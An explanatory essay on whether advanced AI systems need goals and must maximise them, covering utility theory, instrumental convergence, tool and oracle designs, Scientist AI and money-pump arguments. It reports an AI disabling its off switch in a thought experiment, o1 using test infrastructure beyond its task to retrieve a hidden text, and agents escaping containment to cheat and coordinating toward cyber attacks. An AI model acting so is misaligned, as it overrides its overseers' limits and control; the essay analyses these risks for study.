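# Why advanced AI systems need goals, and whether they can avoid pursuing them to the extreme

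## What goals, preferences and maximisation mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that does useful work favours some results or actions over others. A chess program favours moves that tend to win, and a purchasing program places orders that keep a storeroom full. Since the 2000s, researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping such systems from doing harm, have disagreed about how much this implies. Some argue that a sufficiently capable system would have reason to gather resources, protect itself and resist correction, almost whatever its goal. Others reply that a system can have a goal without pursuing it to the limit, or that "goal" is the wrong word for what most AI systems contain. Both sides use terms from economics and philosophy, where several of them have more than one meaning.

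### Agents, preferences and utility

An agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) defines an intelligent system more narrowly, as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. The broader definition is the safer starting point because the narrower one assumes that an agent needs a goal.

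Suppose a workshop gives an agent the job of keeping paperclips in stock. Each Monday the agent reads the stock count and decides what to order and from whom. Its policy is the rule that assigns an action to each situation it can meet, for example "order from supplier A whenever fewer than 500 clips remain". A policy need not mention any purpose. The agent's evaluative criterion is whatever makes it select some actions or outcomes over others, such as ordering paperclips rather than gravel. The criterion may be a formula in the code or something the system learned from examples. It may also be implicit. A programmer who wires in only the 500-clip rule has built in a preference for stocked shelves without stating it.

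A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best, with ties allowed. The agent prefers a full storeroom to a half-full one if it would choose the full one when it could have either; the word "prefers" implies no feeling. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If the result of every action is certain, only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 represent the same preferences as 1, 50, 7,000. The sizes of the numbers also matter when the agent has to choose under risk.

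The standard measure for such choices is expected utility, the average of the possible results' utilities, weighted by probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the value of an uncertain prospect P as V(P) = Σ pᵢ · u(xᵢ), where each xᵢ is a possible result, pᵢ is its probability and u is the utility function. Suppose the workshop agent's utility is the number of clips that arrive. Supplier A always delivers 900 clips, while supplier B delivers 1,200 with probability 0.8 and otherwise none. The expected utility of ordering from A is 900, and that of ordering from B is 0.8 × 1,200 + 0.2 × 0 = 960. An expected-utility maximiser, an agent that picks the option with the highest expected utility, orders from B.

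Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, stresses that the utility function in this sum encodes the agent's preferences, the probabilities encode its beliefs, and the agent uses the two differently. It considers the immediate and long-term consequences of each available action, picks the action that looks best by its utility function, and then updates its beliefs based on what happened. If the workshop agent discovers that B delivers only seven times in ten, the expected utility of B falls to 840 and the agent switches to A, although its preferences have not changed.

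An agent also needs a rule for choosing, and maximising expected utility is one such rule. An agent with the same utilities and probabilities could instead accept any supplier whose expected utility is at least 850, in which case either A or B would be acceptable at the original odds. Economists often don't separate the utilities from the rule, because their theory starts with an agent's preferences and proves that, if these meet certain consistency conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. When economists say in this sense that an agent has a utility function, they are describing a pattern in its choices without specifying how it makes them.

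### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve another goal. If the workshop agent's final goal is a stocked storeroom, then finding out which supplier is reliable and keeping money in the purchasing account are instrumental goals. If the owner starts paying the suppliers directly, the agent no longer has a reason to watch the account balance, but it still has a reason to stock the shelves. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) therefore expects an intelligent agent to revise its instrumental goals routinely as it learns more.

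A system can have an instrumental goal that its designers never wrote into it or even thought of. Scientific American gives the example of a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. The robot would have an incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee while switched off. The example assumes that the robot can foresee someone switching it off and can compare the futures with and without that event, abilities well beyond those needed to carry a cup.

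These terms don't distinguish sensible final goals from foolish ones. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Whether or not this indifference is irrational, the man could still plan very well and be intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Bostrom concludes that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be, which he calls the orthogonality thesis.

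### Three things called a goal

Writers on AI use "goal" for at least three things, and an argument that is sound for one of them can fail for another.

The training target is the score designers use to shape a system. Suppose they train the workshop agent in a simulation and, after each simulated week, adjust it to make the behaviour that raised the storeroom scanner's count more likely. This kind of training by reward is called reinforcement learning. The scanner count is a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what the designers want, which is a workshop that does not run out of usable clips. The count is part of the training procedure, and the finished agent need not compute it.

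A represented target is a description of a result that the system holds internally and uses to compare its options. Bostrom suggests that for an agent to "have" motivations, they may need to be part of its decision processes, so a file containing the words "keep the workshop supplied" is not a target if no part of the program uses it when choosing.

It also matters which result the system represents. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's utility is the number in the register, it can most easily raise its utility by increasing that number directly instead of playing chess, but it gains nothing by doing so if its utility is the number of games it wins in the world. The workshop agent could likewise represent either the scanner count or the clips on the shelf. As long as the scanner is accurate and out of the agent's reach, both versions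 place the same orders and earn the same score in training, so the designers cannot tell from the score alone which one they have built.

*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* similarly distinguishes reinforcement learning agents "whose only goal is to maximize expected reward" from a future design whose utility function values states of affairs. This description of reinforcement learning agents assumes too much. Reward shapes a system during training, but that does not settle whether the trained system internally represents reward, paperclips or no outcome at all.

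An ascribed goal is a pattern that an observer reads into behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting things the intentional stance, and it often works well even when nothing inside the thing corresponds to a goal. Someone who sees the workshop agent reorder whenever stocks run low will say that it is trying to keep at least 500 clips in the storeroom. They will predict its behaviour correctly even if the agent consists of one wired-in rule and doesn't represent any result. Bostrom's example of misusing this stance is a driver who complains that the car "really didn't want to start this morning". A utility function that an economist infers from a person's choices is also an ascribed goal, until someone shows that it corresponds to something in the person's head.

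Much of the disagreement over chess machines comes from switching between these uses. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, summarises Omohundro's argument as the claim that when a computer has the goal of winning at chess, anything in the way of that goal, including humans, comes under threat. An observer may describe both Omohundro's imagined program and an ordinary chess program as trying to win, but the threat requires a particular kind of represented target. Omohundro's program ranks whole futures by the number of games it wins in them, so a future in which somebody unplugs it ranks low. An ordinary chess program ranks board positions, which contain no information about whether somebody is about to unplug it.

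### Scoring results and scoring actions

A criterion can be outcome-based, scoring results however they came about, or action-based, scoring the actions themselves, for example by how closely they resemble what a person would do. The workshop could judge its agent by the number of clips in the storeroom on Friday, or by how closely its orders match those an experienced purchasing clerk would have placed.

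Two weeks might both end with 900 clips on the shelf, but in one the agent bought them, and in the other it diverted a delivery meant for the workshop next door. A criterion that counts clips on Friday scores the two weeks the same. A criterion that measures how closely the agent acts like the clerk scores them differently, assuming the clerk is honest. A designer could try to get the same effect by changing the outcome to "900 clips, honestly bought", so the boundary between the two kinds of criterion depends partly on how finely results are described. The distinction is still useful because a designer who scores results has to think of every objectionable route in advance and write it into the description. Scoring likeness to the clerk instead relies on the clerk not to take such routes.

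Both kinds of evaluative criteria can shape the behaviour of a single system. Developers first train language models to continue text as its human writers did, which scores the output by its likeness to human output. They may then reward the models for solving a problem or finishing a task, which scores the result. The procedure Omohundro describes, in which the agent values an action only for its consequences, fits only outcome-based criteria.

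### Limited means and limited ends

Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* describes the "economic man" of traditional economic theory as someone with stable preferences, ample knowledge of his circumstances and enough computational skill to find the option he ranks highest. No real decision-maker has all three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π must calculate the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the calculation costs more than the prize. Bounded rationality is choice with limited time, information and computation.

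Simon elsewhere defined rational behaviour as behaviour appropriate to given goals within given conditions and constraints. A limit can enter this definition through the constraints, as in bounded rationality, or through the goals, as in bounded utility. A utility function is bounded when its values cannot exceed some ceiling. If the workshop uses 1,000 clips a week and any more are worth nothing to the agent, a delivery of 1,200 has a utility of 1,000. The expected utility of ordering from B then drops from 960 to 0.8 × 1,000 = 800, so the agent orders from A, whose 900 clips count in full. Both utility functions rank the three possible deliveries in the same order, with 1,200 above 900 and 900 above nothing. They still lead to different choices of supplier, because choices under risk depend on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order.

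Improving a system can relax the limits on its means, but it doesn't raise the ceiling in a bounded utility function. For example, an agent might value every additional clip, however many it has, but only have time to compare two suppliers before noon. On a faster computer it will compare two hundred, and it will still value every additional clip.

A maximiser with a ceiling is still a maximiser. The agent with the 1,000-clip ceiling takes whichever option has the highest expected utility, so it will prefer a 96 per cent chance of a full delivery to a 95 per cent chance. Bostrom makes the point with an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that all meet the specification, for as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

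### Where the questions came from

Simon wrote about people and firms. In 1956 he introduced the word "satisficing", from "satisfy" and "suffice", for accepting an option that reaches a set level instead of searching for the best one. He thought this was a more accurate account of how organisms choose. Omohundro applied the economists' model to machines in a talk at the Singularity Summit in September 2007 and in two papers posted that autumn. He conceded that the model describes people badly but predicted that it would describe AI well. *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that self-improvement makes systems converge on the design the economists had described. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), published in conference proceedings in 2008, derives from this a set of "drives", including self-protection and acquiring resources, that advanced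 systems of any design will show unless something counteracts them. Bostrom credited these papers in 2012 but disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. He observed that most people file tax returns without having a drive to do so. He proposed instead the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that agents with widely different final goals are likely to share some instrumental goals because those goals are useful for almost anything.

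Simon describes a chooser who stops at an option that is good enough, while Omohundro describes a machine that corrects its own departures from the economic model. These accounts leave three questions open. First, does an agent need an evaluative criterion to act usefully, and if so, what kind? Second, does having a criterion make the agent an expected-utility maximiser, and does it give agents with very different final goals the same reasons to learn, improve themselves and guard those goals? Third, must an agent that has a criterion pursue it to the limit, or could it settle for less and continue to do so?

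## Why useful action needs a standard of better and worse

An agent needs an evaluative criterion to act usefully, but this claim is weaker than it sounds. To act is to take one of several options. If an agent's actions serve some purpose more often than random choices would, something must have made the agent more likely to choose better options than worse ones. "Evaluative criterion" means whatever does that, so any system that reliably does useful work depends on one.

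Suppose the workshop agent orders each week from one of 200 suppliers, of whom ten deliver what they promise. An agent that picks at random will choose a reliable supplier about one week in twenty. The chance that it does so ten weeks in a row is 1 in 20¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. If an agent does choose reliable suppliers ten weeks in a row, we can conclude that the agent, or whoever programmed it, could tell them from the rest.

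In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give an example of acting without a standard of better and worse: a humanoid robot that moves its joints according to the outputs of an untrained neural network. The robot falls over and stays down, which is useless but harmless. They call a policy like this uninformed, meaning that it carries no information about either the environment or what the designer wants. They add that some uninformed policies may still do better than others on average, so "better than chance" has to mean better than the best policy someone could pick while knowing nothing about either.

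A brick makes a good doorstop without selecting anything, because somebody already chose it over a cushion for its weight. The second premise therefore still holds, but only if the criterion can lie outside the useful thing.

We can therefore infer little about the system itself from this conclusion. The criterion may belong to the designer or the training procedure, it may operate inside the running system, or a user may supply it by throwing away bad outputs. It may concern next year's profits or the next word in a sentence. The three premises don't show that every useful AI represents a future and works towards it, though the phrase "needs goals" could easily suggest that.

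### Five systems in situations nobody foresaw

The location of the criterion matters most when something happens that the designers didn't plan for.

A thermostat's designer builds in a rule to turn on the heat when the sensor reads below the temperature its owner sets. The device compares two numbers and has no description of a warm room. If someone puts a lamp beside the sensor in winter, the heating stays off and the room gets cold. Nothing in the thermostat registers this as a failure, so it doesn't try another way to warm the room.

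A lookup table lists an action for each situation, so a program that uses one only has to find the right row. Chess programmers have built such tables for endgames with seven or fewer pieces by working backwards from checkmate to find which positions are won. They used the criterion that a win is better than a draw to build the table, but a program using the finished table doesn't need to compare outcomes. The table also has no row for a position with eight pieces. A large enough table could in principle reproduce any agent's behaviour, but something would have to fill it in, and it would soon become impractically large. If the storeroom scanner can show 100 different readings, a table covering every possible ten-week record needs 100¹⁰ rows, a one followed by twenty zeros. A system for open-ended work therefore has to produce most of its responses in some other way.

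A chess engine applies its criterion while it plays. It searches possible continuations, scores the positions they lead to and picks the move with the best result it can force. This lets it handle new positions, but it handles a change in what counts as success less well. If a tournament started counting stalemate as a win for the stronger side, an ordinary engine would still avoid stalemate whenever it was ahead.

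A system trained to imitate human actions gets its standard of better and worse from its training. For example, a workshop agent trained to order as the purchasing clerk would learns what counts as a good order only from records of her past orders. When a supplier goes bankrupt for the first time, the agent has no example to copy, and its response depends on how the pattern it learned happens to extend to the new case. Small errors also accumulate. If each order has a 1 per cent chance of differing from what the clerk would have done, the chance that a hundred orders all match is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and each mismatch can leave the storeroom in a state she never let it reach. But the records also reflect the clerk's goals. She is pursuing a goal when she works around a late delivery, and a system that copies her accurately in enough situations will work around late deliveries too.

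A language model in training is usually penalized by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. The text already exists, so the model's predictions can't change what comes next, and training doesn't reward it for influencing anything. When people use the model, it supplies probabilities and a separate routine draws a word. The model continues an unfamiliar request with whatever its learned patterns make likely, which may be sensible or made up. If the text so far is the opening of a ruthless buyer's plan to corner the paperclip market, a likely continuation is more of the plan, which ranks outcomes even though the model was trained only to predict text.

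*Behavior versus structure*, a page from a research group's wiki, argues from cases like these that agent-like structure inside a system is the dangerous part, because it carries over to other inputs even when agent-like behaviour does not. The chess engine suggests a qualification, since its search carries over to new positions, but only to things that its representation covers. Predicting what a system will do in a new situation therefore requires knowing what it can represent as well as whether it searches.

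### Tools that leave the acting to people

If the criterion can be almost anywhere, designers might be able to build powerful systems that have no goals of their own. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known proposal for such systems in 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of AI. His model was Google Maps, which finds a route and leaves the driving to the user. *Tools versus agents*, a post from the debate that followed, gives his definitions of the two kinds of system. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. An agent then takes that action, while a tool tells the user what the action is, what it would probably cause and which other actions would also score well.

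The post imagines someone asking such a system to prevent human suffering. One plan that scores well is to cure all diseases, and another is to kill everybody. An agent might carry out the second plan, whereas a tool displays it and the user rejects it. On these definitions, the tool has an outcome-based evaluative criterion. Karnofsky's safeguard consists entirely of having the user review the plan before anyone carries it out.

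Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in the same year that this step is much harder to build than it sounds. A route is easy to display, but a general planner has to decide what to tell the user about a plan with millions of consequences, so it needs a second criterion for choosing explanations. Designers could score an explanation by how well the user's beliefs match the facts afterwards. But in an example Yudkowsky took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the system replies that he will certainly die of it soon. He despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction of his death true and removes the disease at no cost. If designers instead score an explanation by how well things turn out, a false explanation scores higher than a true one whenever it leads to a better result.

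Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the plans. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a pawn move, the full reason was a tree of billions of positions. If a planner recommends a DNA sequence because the resulting protein cures cancer, its users can't verify for themselves how the protein will fold. He added that a planner can't list and score every possible action, as Karnofsky's description suggests it would. It has to invent good candidates, and it might have to do original research to beat human planners. He therefore thought that a tool would work internally much like an agent.

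The objection about explanations applies only if the system chooses its words for their effect on the reader. A route planner shows distances and road names by a fixed rule, whatever the driver does next, and a designer could require the same of a general planner. But a fixed display may leave the user unable to understand the plan, and then the objection about checking applies in full. Karnofsky's proposal therefore seems sound for plans that people can evaluate, but weak for the plans they most need help with.

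An oracle, a system that only answers questions, raises related problems. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern points out that an oracle might use its answers to manipulate users into asking easy and useless questions, or might simplify or control the world to make questions about it easier to answer. Both problems depend on how the designers score the oracle. If they add up its score over many questions and it chooses answers to raise the total, it has a reason to seek easy questions. This reason disappears if they score each answer separately, against facts that the answer can't affect.

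### Why agents may outcompete tools

Gwern's main argument is that even a safe tool would lose out to agents, for two reasons. The first is economic, since a system that acts by itself doesn't wait for a person. If a purchasing system makes 1,000 decisions an hour and a clerk needs 30 seconds to check each one, the workshop needs more than eight clerks to keep up. Yudkowsky had already observed that most software doesn't offer suggestions at all. A computer reallocates memory without a person's approval, and a trading program that waited for approval would miss the trade.

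Gwern's second reason applies even to systems that only supply information. Learning and reasoning involve actions, such as choosing which data to collect, which experiment to run, how long to think and when to consult a database. A system that has learned to make these choices well will learn faster and answer better than one that takes whatever data it is given. On this view, people who want the best tool will end up training an agent.

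The economic reason is a forecast about what buyers will choose, and laws or liability could change that. A hospital may keep requiring a doctor's signature on every prescription, however slow that is. Regulation would have less effect on the second reason, but that reason supports a weaker conclusion. A system that chooses which measurement would most reduce its uncertainty needs a criterion for comparing measurements, but not one for comparing states of the world next year. Gwern's argument makes it likely that systems will select their own actions, but it doesn't settle how far ahead they will consider the consequences.

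Designers also have a reason to use outcome-based criteria in particular. Marklund and colleagues argue that the great promise of superhuman systems is that they could do things people don't know how to do. A designer who doesn't know how to cure cancer can't provide examples for an AI to imitate, but can reward an agent for finding a cure. They also argue that objectives of this kind are the dangerous ones.

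### Services in place of a single mind

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) objects to the way earlier writers usually treated advanced AI as a rational, utility-directed agent, an abstraction that theorists first developed as an idealised model of human decision makers. Drexler starts from how people produce and use AI systems. Engineers develop systems to perform tasks, and each system provides a service, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. AI can also take over the tasks of AI research, so progress could speed up a great deal without any one system rewriting itself. A broad enough collection of services, including the service of developing new ones, would amount to general intelligence.

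In the workshop, one service might forecast demand, a second compare prices and a third place orders. Each finishes once it delivers its result. The forecasting service has a criterion, accuracy, but it doesn't represent any future state of the storeroom as a goal. If a new material replaces paperclips, the services keep doing their separate jobs until somebody reorganises them.

The obvious reply is that somebody or something has to do the reorganising and decide which services to call and what to do when one fails. If a person decides, the arrangement has the delay that Gwern described. If the owners train a coordinating system and reward it for the number of clips on the shelf on Friday, the whole arrangement selects actions by their results, even though most of its parts do not. Drexler can answer that the coordinating job also divides into limited tasks, with several systems proposing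 plans, others criticising them and people choosing. That arrangement is certainly possible, but this doesn't settle the economic question of whether firms would keep to it if a single system trained from end to end did the job more cheaply.

### A scientist with no stake in the answer

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a stricter separation in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what has been observed and use them to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. They say it could help human scientists, check the actions that other AI systems propose and block the dangerous ones, and help researchers build smarter AI more safely. To keep the system from becoming an agent, they would fix a training objective that doesn't depend on interactions with the real world, or restrict the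 system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if nobody ever saw the answer.

These restrictions matter because a forecast can make itself true. Suppose a predictor publishes forecasts about supplier A. If it announces a shortage, customers rush to order and a shortage follows with probability 0.95. If it announces no shortage, one still follows with probability 0.3. A predictor rewarded for each correct forecast does better by announcing the shortage, since it is then right 95 per cent of the time instead of 70. The reward gives it a reason to cause shortages, although its designers asked only for accuracy. If the designers instead ask how likely a shortage is when nobody reads the forecast, the accurate answer might be 0.3, and the predictor gains nothing by announcing a shortage.

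In July 2026 LawZero, Bengio's research organisation, announced a formal version of the argument. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes a design meant to remove the risk of "implicit agency", goal-seeking that nobody asked for and that may not show in a system's stated answers. This could arise because a system imitates human drives or because training rewards it for approval. Under the new design, the system learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it explains human text without adopting the writers' aims. Its training also never rewards it for the real-world consequences of its answers, a property the researchers call consequence invariance. Separate code, which people can audit, handles searches and other actions, and a guardrail withholds answers that it rates too risky.

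LawZero claims that under stated conditions this training is extremely unlikely to produce a dangerous system, because serious harm would require coordinated dishonesty across many separate answers and the training does not encourage that. The argument depends on those conditions. For example, if engineers later tune the predictor on whether its users were satisfied, the training again depends on the consequences of its answers, and the argument no longer applies.

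Other people can also turn an honest predictor into part of an agent. A short program could ask the predictor which of a hundred orders would most probably fill the storeroom, place that order and repeat the question the next day. The predictor would still have no preference among outcomes, but the combined system would select actions by their consequences. Bengio's group answers this with its guardrail, which only works in systems that include it. The Scientist AI also still has a standard of better and worse, because its training scores hypotheses by how well they explain the evidence. If the safety argument holds, a very capable system could have a standard that never ranks possible futures.

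### Learning to want

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the usual way of making AI more capable leads away from such designs. Developers set a system hard, long tasks and reinforce whatever led to success. These tasks contain obstacles that nobody listed beforehand, so the systems that succeed tend to be those that notice an obstacle, try another route and keep going. Training strengthens the internal machinery that produces this behaviour, and most of all the machinery that works on many tasks, because different tasks require the same persistence. Yudkowsky and Soares make no claim about feelings, but they say the result behaves as if it wants things, in the same sense that a chess engine that defends its queen behaves as if it wants to win.

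Suppose a task has 20 steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of a snag. A system that stops at the first snag finishes about 12 per cent of its attempts (0.9²⁰). A system that gets around nine in ten snags has only a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step, so it finishes about 82 per cent (0.99²⁰). Training that reinforces finished tasks will heavily favour the second system, even though the score doesn't explicitly reward getting around snags.

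One example comes from a 2024 security test of OpenAI's model o1. The model's task was to break into a server and retrieve a hidden text, but the server hadn't started because of a mistake by the testers. The model treated this as another obstacle. It scanned the network, found that it could reach the software that managed the test machines, and used that software to start a new copy of the server with a command that printed the text.

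More recent incidents fit the same description. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes agents that escaped their containment to cheat on their assigned tasks, and that coordinated "toward goals nobody had specified, such as launching cyber attacks". These reports support the claim that present training produces persistence in directions the developers didn't intend, but they don't establish what the persistence was for. An agent that breaks out to score well on its assigned task may have no aim that outlasts the task.

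The argument is weakest here. Training rewards persistence within a task, and a system could have that while representing a new target for each task and dropping it afterwards. A large collection of learned habits for particular kinds of snag might also do well in training without any general problem-solving machinery. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that such habits stop being enough when tasks become long and varied, much as the lookup table did. That seems right, and it makes general machinery likely. But the claim that this machinery comes with a lasting goal of its own is separate, and the arithmetic about snags doesn't bear on it.

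### What theorems say about world models and goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a comparable claim about knowledge in *General agents contain world models*. They show that an agent that does well at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′.

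The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and with probabilities that don't change over time. The agent sees the full state, doesn't randomise, and takes a goal and the history so far as input. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal of depth up to n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest that any policy could achieve. The proof uses only a small set of these goals.

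The proof recovers the agent's model from its choices between either-or goals. Suppose supplier B delivers with probability 0.8, as in the workshop example, and an observer wants to learn this number from the agent's behaviour alone. The observer gives the agent a goal with two branches, "at most k of the next 100 orders to B arrive" and "more than k arrive". The agent's first action shows which branch it has committed to. An agent that always picks the likelier branch chooses "more than k" for every k up to 79 and "at most k" from 80 upwards. The observer can infer the probability from the switch at 80. The agent could not switch in the right place unless it somehow contained that information.

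For any true probability P, the error of the recovered estimate is at most √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With P = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.06 at a depth of 101 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. Even an agent with δ = 0.9, which may do only a tenth as well as the best policy, must have this probability right to within 0.02 if it maintains that performance at a depth of 10,001. But for an event with a probability of 0.001, the bound at δ = 0.1 and depth 101 is nearly 0.005, almost five times the probability itself, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about how likely a rare event is.

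Richens and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They prove that the result doesn't extend to short-sighted agents, because no procedure can recover even partial information about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only at goals to be met immediately after its first action.

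*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomise and to environments they can only partly see. An agent therefore can't avoid learning about its environment by randomising its actions. For randomising agents, the proof requires δ to be below one half.

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that an agent performs well on average over a set of tests, and treats each test as a bet. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.8 and the agent bets on the wrong side with probability w. It then wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, which falls short of the best bet's 0.8 by a fraction of 0.75w. An agent whose shortfall is below 0.075 must therefore bet wrongly less than one time in ten. Nayebi uses the same reasoning to show that such agents need memory. Suppose the scanner reads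 500 clips on two Mondays, but a large delivery is already on its way on only one of them. The right bets about Friday's stock differ, so an agent that can't tell the two Mondays apart must fall short on at least one of them.

None of these results shows that an agent must have a goal of its own. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the goal comes from outside the agent, as an instruction does, and the proof does not cover what the agent does without one. They also note that the theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. An accurate world model, they add, could be used to find good policies for any well-defined objective. An agent that has learned to carry out its users' requests therefore contains information that would serve quite different goals equally well.

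Nayebi comes somewhat closer. When an agent faces a mixture of situations in which the same test calls for opposite bets, it must keep an internal record of which situation it is in. He compares such records to moods, which influence behaviour across many tasks. A record like this could indicate what currently counts as success, but it is still information about the tests. He emphasises that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must draw distinctions the tests don't cover. A lasting preference about the world after the tests end is one such distinction.

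An agent's goal is also hard to infer from its behaviour, partly because any behaviour fits some utility function. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) states that observers can identify the goal in principle, but only if the agent sees everything relevant, maximises utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new environments, and if the observers can design those environments themselves. No present AI system meets these conditions.

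The researcher John Wentworth has hoped to prove something closer to what the argument about goals requires. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* states the intended theorem, which is that if a system steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of possible states, it very probably contains a world model and a search process. A search needs a target, so this would be evidence that the system represents one, at least while the search runs. The post describes the theorem as not yet proved. One difficulty is that a giant lookup table could steer the world just as well with no search inside it. A proof would have to exclude such tables, perhaps because of their size, or count the process that filled them in as part of the system.

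## Whether consistent choice makes an agent a utility maximiser

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences meet four consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Several writers on AI have argued from this result that a very capable agent will be an expected-utility maximiser, because an agent that breaks the conditions will sometimes throw away things it values, and a very capable agent would not do that. The theorem is sound, but the argument also relies on premises that the theorem does not prove.

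### The theorem

The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An order from the unreliable supplier B is a lottery, and so is an outcome that is certain. In the table below, X ≽ Y means the agent likes X at least as much as Y, X ≻ Y means it strictly prefers X, and pX + (1 − p)Z is a lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. The philosopher Elliott Thornley lists the four conditions, or axioms, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023).

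| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The agent prefers one of any two lotteries or likes them equally | X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X |
| Transitivity | Rankings carry over from one pair to the next | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z |
| Independence | Adding the same chance of a third lottery to both sides doesn't change the preference | If X ≻ Y and 0 < p < 1, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z |
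| Continuity | Nothing is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then for some p and q between 0 and 1, pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z |

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them, meaning that the agent likes X at least as much as Y exactly when X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's.

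The utilities come from the agent's choices under risk. Suppose we give "no clips" a utility of 0 and "1,200 clips" a utility of 1. For some probability p, the agent will be indifferent between 900 clips for certain and a lottery that delivers 1,200 with probability p and otherwise none. That p is the utility of 900 clips. For the workshop agent that values every clip equally, p is 900/1,200, or 0.75. For the agent that has no use for more than 1,000 clips, p is 0.9. Supplier B delivers with probability 0.8, so the first agent orders from B and the second from A.

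The axioms do rule out some patterns of choice. In a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1m) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5m), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function fits both preferences, which together violate the independence axiom.

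The theorem distinguishes agents whose preferences fit a utility function from agents whose preferences don't, but it doesn't establish whether the second group fares worse.

### Paying to go round in circles

Omohundro claims that any agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or else it can lose resources without any benefit by its own values. His simplest case is an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. A utility function that ranked Memphis above New York and New York above Chicago would also rank Memphis above Chicago, so no utility function fits these preferences.

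Suppose each move costs a dollar, and the agent will pay that to move to any city it prefers to the one it is in. Starting in New York, it pays to go to Memphis, pays again to go to Chicago and pays a third time to return to New York. It is now back where it started with three dollars less. If it began with $99, it could spend all its money on 33 of these round trips. Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump.

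Omohundro argues that markets and natural selection remove such flaws only where a competitor is already exploiting them. A system that can inspect and rewrite itself would look for every weakness in advance and have an incentive to remove each one if the repair didn't take too many resources, so he expects self-improving systems to converge on the economists' model.

The traveller in his example is short-sighted, though. If it knew all three offers in advance, it would pay to reach Memphis and stop there, because going on would lead back to New York. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) gives a version that also works on an agent with foresight. In terms of the three cities, the agent starts in Memphis and can first pay a dollar to stay there for good. If it declines, it can move to New York for free. If it declines that too, it can either move to Chicago for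 free or stay in Memphis without paying.

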